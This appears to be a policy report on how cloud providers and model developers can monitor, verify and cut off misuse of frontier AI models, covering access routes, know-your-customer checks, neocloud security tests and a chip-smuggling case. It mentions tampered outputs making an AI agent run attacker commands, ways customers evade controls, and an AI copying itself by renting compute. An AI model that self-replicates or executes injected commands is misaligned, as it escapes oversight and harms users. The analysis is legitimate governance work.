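# Monitoring and cutting off misuse of frontier AI models through the large cloud providers

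## The routes to a frontier model and what each company on the route can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the best known, and businesses use them to write software, read documents and carry out long office tasks. Some users want help with fraud, computer break-ins or weapons, which the developers' terms forbid. Many organisations don't deal directly with the developer but reach the model through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. They usually use one of the three largest: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

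The cloud provider holds these customers' accounts and, in many cases, handles their traffic. It could therefore check who they are, record what they ask, search the records for misuse and cut off access. Whether it can do all of this depends on which company operates the software that answers the request.

### The companies and what passes between them

A model developer is the company that trained the model. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. A customer sends the model a prompt and gets back an output. Inference is the process of computing the output from the prompt. Software splits prompts and outputs into tokens, fragments of text a few characters long, and sellers usually charge by the token.

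AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are hyperscalers, very large general cloud companies that sell storage, databases, security tools and many other services. A neocloud is a smaller, newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. *The AI Cloud Stack* (Bajarin, 2026) compares three neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, and finds that all three are trying to add services on top of chip rental. Both kinds of company may offer bare-metal rental, in which the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software. A reseller buys access to a model and sells that access as part of its own product. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has offered its customers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way in a private preview.

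Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the idea that hosting a model gives someone control over its use. Shevlane argued that developers should let people use their systems without giving out copies, so that safe uses stay open while dangerous capabilities do not spread.

### Direct from the developer

Suppose a user asks a model to find a flaw in an old mail server and write code that exploits it. A security tester or a criminal might send that prompt. Telling them apart requires the text of the prompt, the requests before and after it, and some idea of whom the user works for.

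In the simplest case, the engineer's employer buys access directly from the developer. OpenAI sells its newest models through ChatGPT Work, its coding agent Codex and its API (the interface through which other programs call a model), according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The employer opens and pays for an account with OpenAI. Prompts go to servers that OpenAI operates, where its software runs the model and sends back the output. OpenAI therefore has the name on the account, the token count and the text, and it can close the account.

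No cloud company sells the model on this route, though one may well own the servers. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of Microsoft's AI computing capacity goes to OpenAI under long-term contracts. A cloud company that rents out servers this way has one customer for them, the developer, and can measure how heavily the chips are used. It has no list of the developer's own customers, and the engineer's prompt is only a small part of the very large load it can measure.

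### Through a managed model service

A managed model service is a cloud product that runs a model for customers, who send requests and never hold the weights. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS version. The customer's program signs its request with AWS credentials, AWS checks the permissions, and the prompt goes to a copy of the model inside a Model Deployment Account. AWS's *Data protection*, as it stood in April 2026, describes how these accounts work. Each model developer has one in each AWS region, but the Bedrock team owns and operates it. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's inference software into the account. The developer cannot enter the account, so it has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs.

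Ontiveros and colleagues point out that Anthropic is the seller of record for its Claude models on Bedrock and that its terms govern their use. AWS sends the invoice and takes an infrastructure fee and a share of the revenue. AWS also holds the evidence of whether the engineer followed Anthropic's rule about exploit code.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry, its own managed service. Microsoft tells customers that OpenAI cannot obtain their prompts and outputs, and that Microsoft stores and processes data partly to monitor for uses that break the product terms. For other models it hosts behind an API, Microsoft describes itself as the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Google has the same role for the Google-managed version of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. The operator's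 position comes mainly from running inference, which Google Cloud calls the hardest layer to control because every prompt, every output and the model's intermediate working pass through it.

For some models on Bedrock, AWS's software may handle text that no employee can open. Amazon (2026) advertises hardware-enforced security with "zero operator access at the chip" for the GPT-5.6 models, and it describes two specialised cybersecurity models from OpenAI as built so that nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs. An automated classifier, which labels traffic as probably harmful or harmless, could still work under those conditions if it ran inside the sealed system, but a human investigator could not. Amazon also states for each model whether use requires sharing data with the developer (for GPT-6 Astra it does not), and retention rules determine how long any record lasts.

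### A developer's model on rented servers

AWS customers can also buy Claude through a service in which Anthropic runs the model and AWS supplies the login, billing and machines. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* says that the customer signs up in the AWS console, then tells Anthropic its name, type of organisation, country and intended use. When the engineer sends the prompt, a gateway checks the AWS credentials and forwards a signed proof of identity to Anthropic. Anthropic runs the model, limits how much each customer may use, and is the data processor for prompts and outputs. AWS processes billing and identity metadata. The engineer is using the same model and cloud account as on Bedrock, but Anthropic can now see the prompt about the mail server and AWS cannot.

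The location of the servers has little to do with what each company can see. In July 2026 AWS was telling customers of this product that Anthropic would process their data outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chose. Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure for workspaces created since 18 September, but the two companies' roles have not changed.

Claude in Microsoft Foundry belongs here too, although it appears in the same catalogue as the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself. Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, and Anthropic operates the service in both. Some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure's infrastructure, and every Claude model that Foundry sells can run on Anthropic's own. InfoQ (2026) noted that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust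 and safety staff, so customer data may leave Azure even under the Azure-hosted option, which some buyers had not expected. It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic models through Foundry because of how they handle data.

An organisation that uses both OpenAI models and Claude in Foundry gets one bill, but Microsoft can examine what it asks the OpenAI models and Anthropic can examine what it asks Claude. Anyone who proposes that "the cloud provider" should monitor prompts therefore has to specify which product.

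### An open-weight model that the customer runs itself

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B or gpt-oss 20B. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* describes two ways to use either one on Google Cloud. Customers can call a version that Google manages or deploy the model themselves. With the managed version, Google is in the same position as AWS on Bedrock.

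A customer that wants the most independence rents a bare-metal server from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, copies the weights onto it and installs its own serving software. The engineer's prompt then goes from a laptop to a machine that the employer controls. The cloud company knows who pays for the server and for how many hours, and it can measure the electricity, the load on the chips and the amount of data crossing the network. It does not ordinarily read what is in the server's memory. The developer sees nothing, because it has no role after the download. The cloud company can switch the server off, but the customer can load the same weights onto another one, so open-weight models offer a way around such controls.

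### What the meter shows

The table compares the four routes. The last column is based on who controls the login, the servers and the weights, though a contract may limit how a company is allowed to use that control.

| Route | Account and payment details | Volume of use | Prompts and outputs | Chip activity | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; a landlord sees only the developer's total load | Developer, for any customer; a landlord, only for the developer as a whole |
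| Managed model service that the cloud company operates (Bedrock, OpenAI models in Foundry, Google-managed Claude) | Cloud company | Cloud company; the developer learns at least its total sales | Cloud company's systems, though perhaps not its staff | Cloud company | Cloud company, for any customer; developer, by withdrawing the model |
| Developer's model on rented servers (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Foundry, Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud) | Cloud company and developer | Developer, by request; cloud company, through the bill | Developer | Developer; cloud company, where it owns the servers | Developer or cloud company |
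| Open-weight model on a server that the customer rents | Cloud company | Customer; cloud company sees hours of rental, not requests | Customer | Customer and cloud company | Cloud company, until the customer moves the weights elsewhere |

Any of these routes can also include a reseller. If the engineer's employer buys the model as part of a reseller's software, the cloud company or developer that supplies the reseller has an account in the reseller's name. It learns who the employer is only if the reseller tells it.

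Metering a chip does not reveal what a model is asked, although proposals to "monitor compute" sometimes conflate the columns for chip activity and prompts. A meter records hours, power draw, memory use and traffic between chips. These figures can show that a customer is running something large, and may help distinguish training a new model from serving an existing one, but they reveal almost nothing about subject matter. The serving software turns every prompt into a list of numbers and puts it through the same weights in the same sequence of multiplications, whatever the words mean. A request to exploit a mail server and a request to translate a hotel brochure put nearly the same load on the hardware if the two requests are equally long and so are their answers.

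That is a serious limit, because so much of cloud companies' AI business is renting out machines. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that infrastructure rental made up more than 80% of the AI business at both Azure and Google Cloud. At AWS, Bedrock's share of AI revenue had risen from 9% to 37% in a year. Oracle and the neoclouds earned almost nothing from selling tokens. These are shares of revenue, not users, and a good part of the rental income comes from model developers, who can watch their own customers. Even so, a hyperscaler can examine prompts in only a minority of what it sells, and a typical neocloud in almost none.

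### Where the leading models are on sale

The three hyperscalers' managed services nonetheless carry most of the strongest models, and their catalogues have quickly become more alike. All three offer Claude. Google Cloud lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and offers the Claude family in two forms, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. The Anthropic-managed form became generally available in October 2026, according to Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*.

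Among the big clouds, OpenAI's models were for a long time available mainly through Microsoft. A change to the two companies' partnership allowed other providers to offer them (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Amazon's log lists a limited preview on Bedrock in April 2026 and general availability of GPT-6 Astra there on 8 September. OpenAI has confirmed that its frontier models are generally available on AWS. Microsoft first offered GPT-6 Astra on Foundry through a limited access programme. On 21 October, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud as well.

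All three hyperscalers now offer OpenAI's models, though Google's version began with tighter limits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) described it as an invitation-only test that customers could not use for live products, and Fried reported that general availability would follow within weeks. Google claims to be the only hyperscaler with all three leading families of closed models, since the other two lack Google's own Gemini. DataCenterNews US reported that OpenAI's models would also go on sale through a smaller outlet, Oracle's cloud marketplace.

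Fried observes that the Google deal appeals to OpenAI partly because corporate customers don't need a separate relationship with OpenAI. Each such sale adds a customer whom the cloud company knows but the developer may not.

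## Why hyperscalers are proposed as gatekeepers, and how neoclouds compare

Large cloud providers are an obvious place to check for misuse because they know the customer and also carry the traffic. AI policy researchers who make this argument have focused mostly on rented servers and on who is training new models, so parts of it need changing before they fit a service such as Bedrock. The argument rests on four claims: a few companies hold most of the cloud market, they already keep much of the information a check would need, they can end rented access at any time, and each of them sells models from several developers.

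### Four claims about the cloud business

A regulator who wanted to reach most cloud customers would have three companies to deal with. In the third quarter of 2026, the world market for cloud infrastructure was worth $168 billion, of which AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share of 61% has barely changed in three years. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* gives 61%, 62% and 63% for the same quarter of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Neoclouds are smaller and more numerous. CoreWeave, by far the largest in 2025, now has about 2% of the market, and McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 neoclouds, of which ten to 15 operate at meaningful scale in the United States.

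These shares cover every kind of cloud infrastructure, including payroll databases, so they are weak evidence about access to frontier models. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing Reuters on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds (about $2.16 billion out of nearly $4.6 billion), up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. A check at Amazon and Google alone would therefore have missed about half of Anthropic's sales. Revenue also shows only which company billed the customer, which may not be the company that ran the model.

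*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud companies collect data on their customers and how they use the hardware because they need it to send invoices, plan capacity and meet legal duties. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) concludes that controls based on such data need not reduce anyone's privacy. That seems right for records of how much hardware customers use and for how long, but it doesn't extend to prompts, which a cloud company can charge for without reading.

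Large cloud companies also employ security staff, because clients with sensitive data expect it, and they have some experience of looking for forbidden material. Heim and colleagues mention laws that require these companies to detect and report child sexual abuse images. They compare the role they propose to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding, and banks, which do much the same for money transfers. Far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, so the hosts should be easier to supervise.

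The strongest of the four claims is that cloud providers can cut off a customer's access. Heim and Egan, writing to the US Department of Commerce about whether its export controls on AI chips should also cover remote access, argued that once a chip has been exported, nobody can control what it does or who gets it next. A cloud company sells computing by the hour and can restrict or stop the supply at any stage. They therefore advised against barring whole countries. They preferred to check the identity of the heaviest users and refuse those on a government list, since the supplier could tighten the rules quickly if the danger grew. A customer of a managed model service keeps even less after losing access, because it never holds the weights. It does keep whatever the model has already produced, such as working exploit code, even after its account is closed.

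A hyperscaler that offers many models can also connect requests made to different ones. If the engineer with the mail server asks Claude for exploit code on Bedrock, gets a refusal, rewords the request for GPT-6 Astra and then tries an open-weight model, AWS has all three attempts under one account, while each developer could at best know about its own model. This advantage is smaller on Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs Claude and Microsoft can examine only part of the sequence, and it disappears if the engineer uses three clouds. Heim and Egan foresaw a similar problem with training runs, which a customer might split among providers to stay under a reporting threshold. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

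### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues divide the cloud company's possible work into four roles. They define cloud companies as those that rent out hardware flexible enough for customers to run what they like. In a footnote, they exclude managed model services from this definition but add that the roles could still help regulate those services. Their judgements about what is feasible therefore apply to rented servers, and several of them change for managed model services.

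As a **securer**, the cloud company protects the weights, the developer's methods and the customers' data. It uses familiar measures such as building guards, current firmware, firewalls and barriers between customers. Heim and colleagues think these are probably good enough against opportunists if customers also do their part, but not against expert attackers with money and patience. More is at stake on a managed service such as Bedrock, where AWS keeps copies of several developers' models. A thief who got hold of one could run it without an account, and AWS could neither log the use nor cut it off.

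The **record keeper** records who used which resources and how much. Governments could use the totals to follow trends in AI development. The records also link accounts to real people or companies and help investigators work out who was responsible after an incident. Heim and colleagues rate this role as highly feasible because providers already do it. They would have providers keep most of the detail in-house until an authority with legal grounds asked for it. They treat routine reporting to government as a separate obligation.

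A **verifier** has to check whether the customer is who it says it is and whether its activity matches what it has told the provider, whereas keeping records requires no judgement about their contents. In the paper's example, a developer says it is training several small models, which would fall below a reporting threshold. The provider compares that claim with the measured use of the chips and flags a mismatch. It might spot-check low-risk customers and check others continuously, and it could ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an odd transfer. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably check the identity of large customers and tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. They also think providers can estimate how much computing a job consumed. For now, they rule out verifying details of the code or data without looking at them directly.

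On Bedrock, Amazon's software handles the text of every prompt, which largely removes that obstacle. A hyperscaler checking a managed service would know much more than the provider the paper describes, but its checks would also be much more intrusive. Heim and colleagues answer worries about privacy by saying that their scheme concerns a small number of corporations with enormous computing bills. That answer doesn't apply to a managed service that ordinary businesses use to summarise their correspondence.

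The **enforcer** refuses or limits access. Closing an account is highly feasible and already common. Providers can also take milder steps, such as slowing a customer down, capping its resources, stopping one job, or holding a job until a regulator approves it. They need no new law for this if their terms of service forbid the conduct. Stopping a particular model on rented hardware is harder, since the provider would have to look inside the customer's system to know which model is running. On a managed service, the operator chose the model and can withdraw it from one customer or all of them.

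Heim and colleagues argue that verification and enforcement should be treated as distinct, even when the same company does both. A provider may cut off a customer based on police intelligence without having detected anything itself. When it does detect a violation, the right response may be to report it to the authorities.

### Whether the developer could do it alone

One objection is that the model developer can already do all of this. The developer wrote the rules, knows the model's weaknesses and has the most practice in recognising attempts to exploit them. If it also has the customer's name and prompts, involving a second company adds cost and more people who might see confidential text.

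The objection is mostly sound for direct sales, and nearly as sound for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the prompts. On those routes, the cloud company can contribute a verified identity, a payment history and a second way to cut off access, but it cannot judge what customers ask.

The objection fails on Bedrock because Anthropic cannot see the logs. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse certain requests, and that training applies wherever the model runs. But detecting that one customer has sent forty versions of a refused request requires a record of all forty, which AWS, not Anthropic, could keep. When a customer runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud company is the only outside party with any control over the customer.

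Another argument for involving cloud companies is that developers may not be trustworthy. Heim and colleagues observe that governments depend on AI companies' reports about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A cloud company can check a developer's claims about its computing against usage records. This is a good reason to have someone check on developers, but a weaker one for having cloud companies police the developers' customers. Cloud companies also have their own interests, since Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell its models and compete with it. Heim and colleagues propose their scheme as an addition to duties on developers, which fits the facts better than choosing between the two, since which company can monitor and cut off misuse depends on the product.

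### The same tasks at a hyperscaler and at a neocloud

Someone turned away by a hyperscaler may look for a smaller supplier, so it matters what neoclouds can do about misuse. The table separates the product from the company that sells it, because hyperscalers rent out servers as well as selling managed services. People tend to overlook this and compare those managed services with bare-metal rental, which McKinsey describes as the dominant neocloud business. A tenant is one of several customers sharing a cloud provider's infrastructure. The table's entries describe what each arrangement makes possible, and a given company may do less.

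| Task | Managed model service at a hyperscaler | Managed model service at a neocloud | Bare-metal rental from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account, login and payment details; a reseller's own customers stay out of view | The same; a marketplace may stand between the neocloud and the user | Contract and payment details for whoever rents the server, not for that company's users |
| Logs | Every request, with its text if the product and contract allow | The same | Hours, power and network volume; the customer holds any log of requests |
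| Abuse detection | Classifiers can work on the text and compare use of several developers' models | Classifiers can work on the text; with an open-weight model there is no developer to act as a second check | Scale and type of work only, plus tips from outside |
| Tenant isolation | The provider's job at every layer | The provider's job at every layer | No neighbours on the server itself; the network, management systems and reused machines remain a risk |
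| Suspension | By account, by model or both | By account or model, but other sellers may offer the same open-weight model | By server or account; the provider cannot single out one use |

How much misuse a provider can see depends mostly on whether it sells a managed service or bare metal. A neocloud that runs a model for its customers can see a request for an exploit as well as Amazon can, and Amazon sees about as little as a neocloud does when it rents out a bare server.

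Larger providers can also better afford to detect abuse and suspend customers. Detecting abuse takes specialists, and neoclouds have less money to hire them. Their main business is renting out GPUs, the processors most AI runs on, and McKinsey cites reports that such businesses keep only 14% to 16% of revenue as gross profit after labour, power and depreciation. McKinsey also calculates that returns are flat if customers use less than about 80% of the capacity. Some neoclouds get more than half their revenue from one or two customers. Suspending one of those would leave many expensive chips idle and might endanger the company, so the neocloud has a strong incentive to accept any explanation the customer offers. AWS had $46 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026 and could lose almost any ordinary customer with little effect on its revenue.

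### What the ClusterMAX tests found

Tenant isolation is the task with the most direct evidence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, rates GPU clouds in its ClusterMAX series. For the latest round, its staff used 32 clusters (groups of linked servers) from 25 providers as customers would, between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the results. The testers say they invented no new methods and relied on experience, AI models and public descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old.

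With that, they could see information about other tenants on shared systems, including how heavily those tenants were using their chips. On some machines they broke out of the software compartment meant to contain them, and in some places they could read other tenants' data. At one provider, a series of faults let them run their own code inside another tenant's environment, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own. The exposed customers across the affected providers included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency.

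The causes were mostly neglect. One provider was running software more than two years out of date. Others had not properly set up the keys that divide a shared network among customers, and on one such network the testers could list 532 machines and endpoints, some of which evidently belonged to other customers. Another provider gave each tenant a separate monitoring dashboard, but a single key behind the dashboards gave access to every tenant's records. Nanos and colleagues use the term "bad design" only for systems in which one such mistake is enough to expose another customer.

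One of the exposed tenants was a prominent seller of access to open-weight models, both directly to the public and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Other tenants on the same infrastructure could have read its users' prompts, and an attacker might also have altered the answers. An AI agent that runs its model's commands without asking the user would then have carried out the attacker's instructions on the user's computer. These users had chosen a model and a price, and many would not have known whose servers they were using.

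Weak isolation also undermines the other tasks. If one tenant can act from inside another's environment, the log will record the wrong tenant, and a provider that closes the account will punish the victim. A know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is and who owns or directs it, helps little against an intruder using someone else's account.

The testers told every provider what they had found, and within their 90-day limit they either received written confirmation of a fix or checked it themselves. After an earlier round, one company's marketing team twice asked them to remove or reword a sentence about what they had been able to see. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The most they found at the others was a contact address. AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle all publish terms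 for outside researchers, and Azure and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws.

This is good evidence that many smaller clouds were careless about keeping customers apart, but it is not direct evidence about misuse monitoring. The testers did not try to commit fraud or write malware to see whether anyone would notice, so a provider could pass every check without ever looking for abuse. The article leaves most of the worst companies unnamed, so readers can't use it to avoid them. It describes faults case by case and doesn't count how many providers had each one, though it does report that only a handful of the neoclouds had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. The conditions were also slightly artificial in at least one case, where the provider blamed a missing safeguard on its hurry to get machines to the testers.

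The testers also found a problem at a hyperscaler, Azure, which has a Gold rating from ClusterMAX. In the environments they examined, its Nvidia driver was older than the minimum safe version. Azure passed four other checks, all of which an unnamed provider with a Bronze rating failed.

### Why a neocloud's limited view is sometimes deliberate

Nanos and colleagues list as a bad design any control that lets a provider's employees open a tenant's logs without the tenant's permission, but an investigator of misuse might want that access. A developer that rents servers from a neocloud is placing weights worth billions on another company's machines, so it has good reason to keep that company from accessing them. Leading AI labs therefore rent bare-metal servers and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access to systems. They also insist on "zero-trust" rules, under which no person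 or machine gets access merely for being inside the network.

The arrangement weakens misuse control only slightly when the tenant is OpenAI or Anthropic, because they can monitor their own customers. It weakens control much more when the tenant is an unfamiliar company running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and the two rentals may look much alike from the outside.

A neocloud may at least know its tenants. A neocloud with three large customers has negotiated each contract, and its engineers probably talk regularly with the customers' engineers. It could well notice a front company that would get past a hyperscaler's automated sign-up. But the biggest tenants are often hyperscalers and AI developers whose identities are already clear, and knowing them well does not tell the neocloud anything about the people who use their services.

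The two kinds of company also overlap more than their names suggest. Nanos and colleagues report that a growing number of neoclouds sell model access from the same infrastructure that they rent out by the hour. Selling model access had brought in very little by May 2026, but McKinsey says investors commonly expect neoclouds to move into managed services, where margins are better. Each neocloud that does so can see its customers' prompts and has to decide what to do about them. Model developers are also entering the cloud market. Synergy now counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, the same share as CoreWeave.

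Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples, and McKinsey says hyperscalers will pay extra for capacity that is ready to use. A request to a hyperscaler's service could therefore run on a neocloud's hardware. The hyperscaler would still have the customer's account and any log of the prompt, but the security of the prompt and the model weights would depend partly on how well the neocloud secured its building, network and management systems.

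### A landlord that cut off a neocloud

Suppliers can refuse to deal with neoclouds. Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, kept large numbers of Nvidia servers in Malaysia. The US government suspected it of smuggling restricted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, American inspectors who visited its Malaysian site in late 2024 reportedly found that servers that should have been running were still in their crates. Nvidia's chief executive told a US Senate committee that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after it resisted inspections of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

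Megaspeed's largest site by far was at Bridge Data Centres, which rents out space and power for servers and is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. In February 2026 Bridge wrote to its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts Bridge had set aside for Megaspeed. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge gave no reason in the letter. Bridge was trying to borrow billions of dollars at about that time, and having a tenant under American investigation probably made that harder.

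Nine months later, on 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying advanced American technology without a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Malaysia then advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). A second landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that rented 18 megawatts. Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026) also reports that data centre owners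 are examining such tenants more closely now that Washington has moved to stop neoclouds in the region from giving Chinese customers remote use of advanced Nvidia chips.

Bridge's decision shows that a landlord can remove a neocloud without waiting for a government to blacklist it. But ending a lease is a crude measure. It affects every customer whose work ran at the site, lawful or not, and in this case it came more than a year after the crates were reportedly discovered. Bridge also rented out only space and power and did not own the servers. A neocloud that loses its building can try to install its machines elsewhere, whereas a cloud company that suspends an account keeps the chips. In April, nobody outside the companies seemed to know what had happened to the servers at Bridge's site. The suspicion was about where the chips were going and who controlled them, and nothing in the accounts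 of the case suggests that either landlord had found out what Megaspeed's customers were using them for.

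## Checking who the customer is

A supplier has to know who a customer is before it can monitor the customer or cut it off. Banks developed know-your-customer checks for this purpose. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending them to companies that rent out computing power. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. Most of the rules that governments have since proposed or adopted concern Chinese companies' use of American chips, and very few address who may send prompts to a model.

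### The checks in order

The provider first looks up the customer's legal entity in a company register, confirms that the person opening the account may act for the company, and checks whether the payment comes from the same company. This costs little per customer, but a company formed last week for a dishonest purpose passes as easily as an old one. Egan and Heim mention a less familiar benefit. If an AI system acting by itself tried to rent computing power to copy itself, requiring a genuine legal entity would make that harder.

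Identity checks also drive away some honest customers. In *Tell HN* (2025), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user complained that they had paid OpenAI for API credits before learning they had to give personal data to an outside verification company to use them. OpenAI refused a refund, and the user said they were moving to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

The next step, which takes the most skilled labour, is to find out who owns the customer. A company may belong to a holding company that belongs to another, each in a different country, and some registers don't show owners. Someone has to follow the chain and decide when to stop. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, names anonymous shell companies as one of the main ways to get around any restriction on Chinese renters.

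Location is easy to check because software can do it. The supplier compares the billing address with the network address from which the customer connects. A customer can disguise the network address with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. Even an accurate location may mislead, since a subsidiary may be in a different country from its parent.

The supplier then asks what the customer intends to do. It can later compare the answer with the customer's activity, though it sees much less of that activity on rented servers than on a managed model service. An honest answer can also go out of date within weeks, for example if a customer that rented chips to rank videos decides to use them to train a language model.

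A customer that plans to resell access should either name its own customers or show that it checks them. Resellers may well resist, because the cloud company might use the customer list to sell to those customers directly. Even so, the US government has demanded such lists for some chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, opened exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau's default had been to refuse these exports. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must describe how the recipient will check its customers to keep forbidden users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list the intended remote users in China and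 certain other countries.

Finally, the supplier checks again after changes such as new owners or a sudden rise in the customer's use. Egan and Heim point out that providers can convert the chip-hours on a bill into a total number of operations, so the trigger could be automatic. It would miss a customer that spreads its work over several providers. Repeating the checks also costs money for as long as the account is open, whereas the earlier steps are mostly a one-time cost.

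Tan expects cloud companies to pay most of this cost, because the US Government Accountability Office has found the Bureau of Industry and Security already stretched by checks on physical chips. He warns that foreign data centres might respond by buying fewer American chips and more Chinese ones. Chinese suppliers currently have few chips to export, so this is probably some years off.

### A subsidiary that buys through a reseller

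Suppose the engineer with the mail server works for a software company registered in Singapore. A holding company owns it, and a group headquartered in Shanghai owns the holding company. The Singapore company buys computing and model access from a reseller in Japan, which buys from a hyperscaler.

The hyperscaler checks the reseller and finds a real Japanese company with Japanese owners and an address in Japan. When asked about its intended use, the reseller says that it provides AI services to businesses. All of this is true, but the hyperscaler won't learn about Singapore or Shanghai unless it asks about resale and the reseller names its customers.

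If the reseller does, the Singapore company passes the entity and location checks too. The link to Shanghai appears only when someone traces the holding company's owner. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the bureau's May 2026 guidance confirms that a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence to receive exports of advanced chips, wherever the company itself is. The requirement dates from November 2023. A supplier that checked only addresses would therefore miss the licence requirement in this case.

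The reseller could also mix the Singapore company's requests with those of a hundred other clients under a single account. If the hyperscaler then noticed an attempt to write exploit code, it could only suspend the reseller and all its clients. Requiring the reseller to attach a separate identifier to each client's requests would help, even if only the reseller knew the clients' real names.

### OpenAI's rules for resellers and gateways

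Model developers face the same problem with gateways, services that give customers one connection to many developers' models. OpenAI's *Business terms* let customers build the API into their own products and offer them to end users. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the secret codes that identify an account, and from getting around usage limits.

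An application that passes the user's text to the model and returns the answer unchanged gives the user nearly everything a resold API key would. Since October 2026, OpenAI has required gateways that resell its models to get its approval. Approval gives OpenAI a known company to hold responsible and lets OpenAI withdraw permission. It doesn't identify the gateway's users unless OpenAI also requires the gateway to check who they are and share the results.

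### Tiered access

Few suppliers would want to trace the owners of every small business that uses a model to summarise its email. Tiered access avoids this by requiring more vetting for stronger or more dangerous models. Customers might need only a payment card to use an ordinary model, while a model specialised in finding software flaws might be open only to security teams that can show whose systems they are testing. The Hacker News user thought that OpenAI required identification for GPT-5 but not for the older GPT-4o. That would be a simple form of tiered access, but one user's impression is weak evidence of a company's policy.

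Cloud providers have set different conditions for the same developer's models. A company that Google had not invited to its October preview of OpenAI's models could buy GPT-6 Astra from Amazon. Limits like Google's may have little to do with misuse, since suppliers also ration new products while they add capacity. A developer that wants the same vetting everywhere has to write it into its contract with each provider.

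Tiers for rented chips usually depend on how much computing the customer uses. Egan and Heim would apply their scheme only above a threshold of total operations, set high enough to exempt everyone except developers of frontier models and revised as training becomes more efficient. Tan similarly suggests a strict audit once a renter passes a certain amount of computing. Quantity is a sensible guide when the concern is training, which takes enormous numbers of chips. For a managed model service, the tier has to depend on what the model can do, because the engineer's request for an exploit might use less computing than translating a morning's worth of brochures.

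### Why the law separates renting chips from using a model

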